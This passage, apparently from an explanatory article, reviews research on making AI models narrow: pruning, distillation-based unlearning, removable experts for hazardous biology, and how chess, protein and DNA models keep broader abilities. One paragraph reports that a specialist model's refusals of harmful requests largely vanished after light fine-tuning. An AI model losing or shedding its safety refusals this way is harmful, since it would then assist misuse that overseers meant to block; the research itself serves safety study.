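| Medical questions | – | 42.9% → 44.7% | 50.6% → 47.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | about 0% | 18.5% → 0% | 71.3% → 0.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 25% | 39.3% → 29.8% | 44.2% → 23.1% |
| Easy science (ARC-Easy) | 25% | 70.5% → 57.4% | 76.3% → 47.9% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 50% | 75.8% → 60.7% | 77.3% → 64.2% |

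The models lost almost all of their ability in mathematics, but they still scored above chance on science and common sense. Many of the general questions they still answered were about subjects close to medicine, such as biology or health. The lost abilities could also be partly recovered. The specialist models had refused nearly all harmful requests, but one complied with about 40% of them after fine-tuning on 400 general examples.

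Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found a more lasting way to remove a skill. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then trained it to match the outputs of a model that had seen only English. It then behaved almost identically to the English-only model but relearned Korean much faster. A network that started from random weights and trained on the same outputs relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The pattern was the same when they kept addition and subtraction but removed multiplication and division.

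Pruning needs little data because it keeps trained weights, but those weights may also allow unwanted skills to return. Distilling into a new network avoids this if the teacher no longer shows the unwanted skills, but it takes more training.

Developers can also train a model so that they can remove a subject later. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), examples of an unwanted subject update only the weights set aside for it. Those weights are switched off for all other examples, so the model learns to work without them, and the developer deletes them after training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts. Removing hazardous biology lowered the model's MMLU score, and 57–75% of the fall came from ten biology and health subjects that made up 15% of the questions. Both methods remove one subject from a general model, which is a much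 smaller change than keeping only one.

### What a model trained for one task can do

A model's breadth depends on its training data, the inputs and outputs it can handle, and its objective.

| System | Training data | Inputs and outputs | What the objective rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess predictor | Chess games | Chess notation | Anything that helps predict moves |
| Protein model | Protein sequences | Amino acids | Anything that helps predict residues |
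| Language model fine-tuned on one task | Varied text, then examples of the task | Any text | Good answers on the task, with no penalty for keeping other skills |

A model trained to predict chess moves can do little outside chess, but it also learns to estimate the players' strength, because that helps it predict their moves. Similarly, a protein model trained to fill in hidden residues can help predict the effects of mutations and which residues touch in the folded protein. Narrow data therefore limit a model to a domain but not to a single task, and the model can still be powerful within that domain.

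A protein model cannot answer a legal question, however much biology it infers, because it reads and writes only amino acids and its training data contain no law. The restricted alphabet is the weaker barrier, since people can encode other problems in it. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) wrote eight-bit strings in DNA letters for Evo 2, a family of models trained on DNA. If A stands for 0 and C for 1, for example, the rule "flip every bit" turns AAAAAACC into CCCCCCAA.

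After seeing 128 examples of a hidden rule, the 7- and 40-billion-parameter versions of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, gave exactly the right output for a new string more than 40% of the time, averaged over 100 rules. The language model Qwen3-14B did so nearly 35% of the time, although the long runs of a few symbols may have favoured Evo 2. Training on DNA had therefore produced some ability to infer abstract rules unrelated to biology. But the prompt contained all the information needed to solve these puzzles. Breslow and colleagues left out questions such as naming a country's capital, which require knowledge that a DNA model could not have learned.

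A language model fine-tuned for one task may still be able to do many others, because it already had broad abilities and ordinary fine-tuning is not designed to remove them. *PragReST* (2026) describes Qwen3 models fine-tuned to understand implied meaning. After this training, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 71.6% to 70.7% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and from 97.4% to 97.0% on MATH-500. Its AIME score stayed at 80%. Other fine-tuning has done far more damage. Training models to imitate mathematics solutions, for example, lowered their scores on many unrelated tests.
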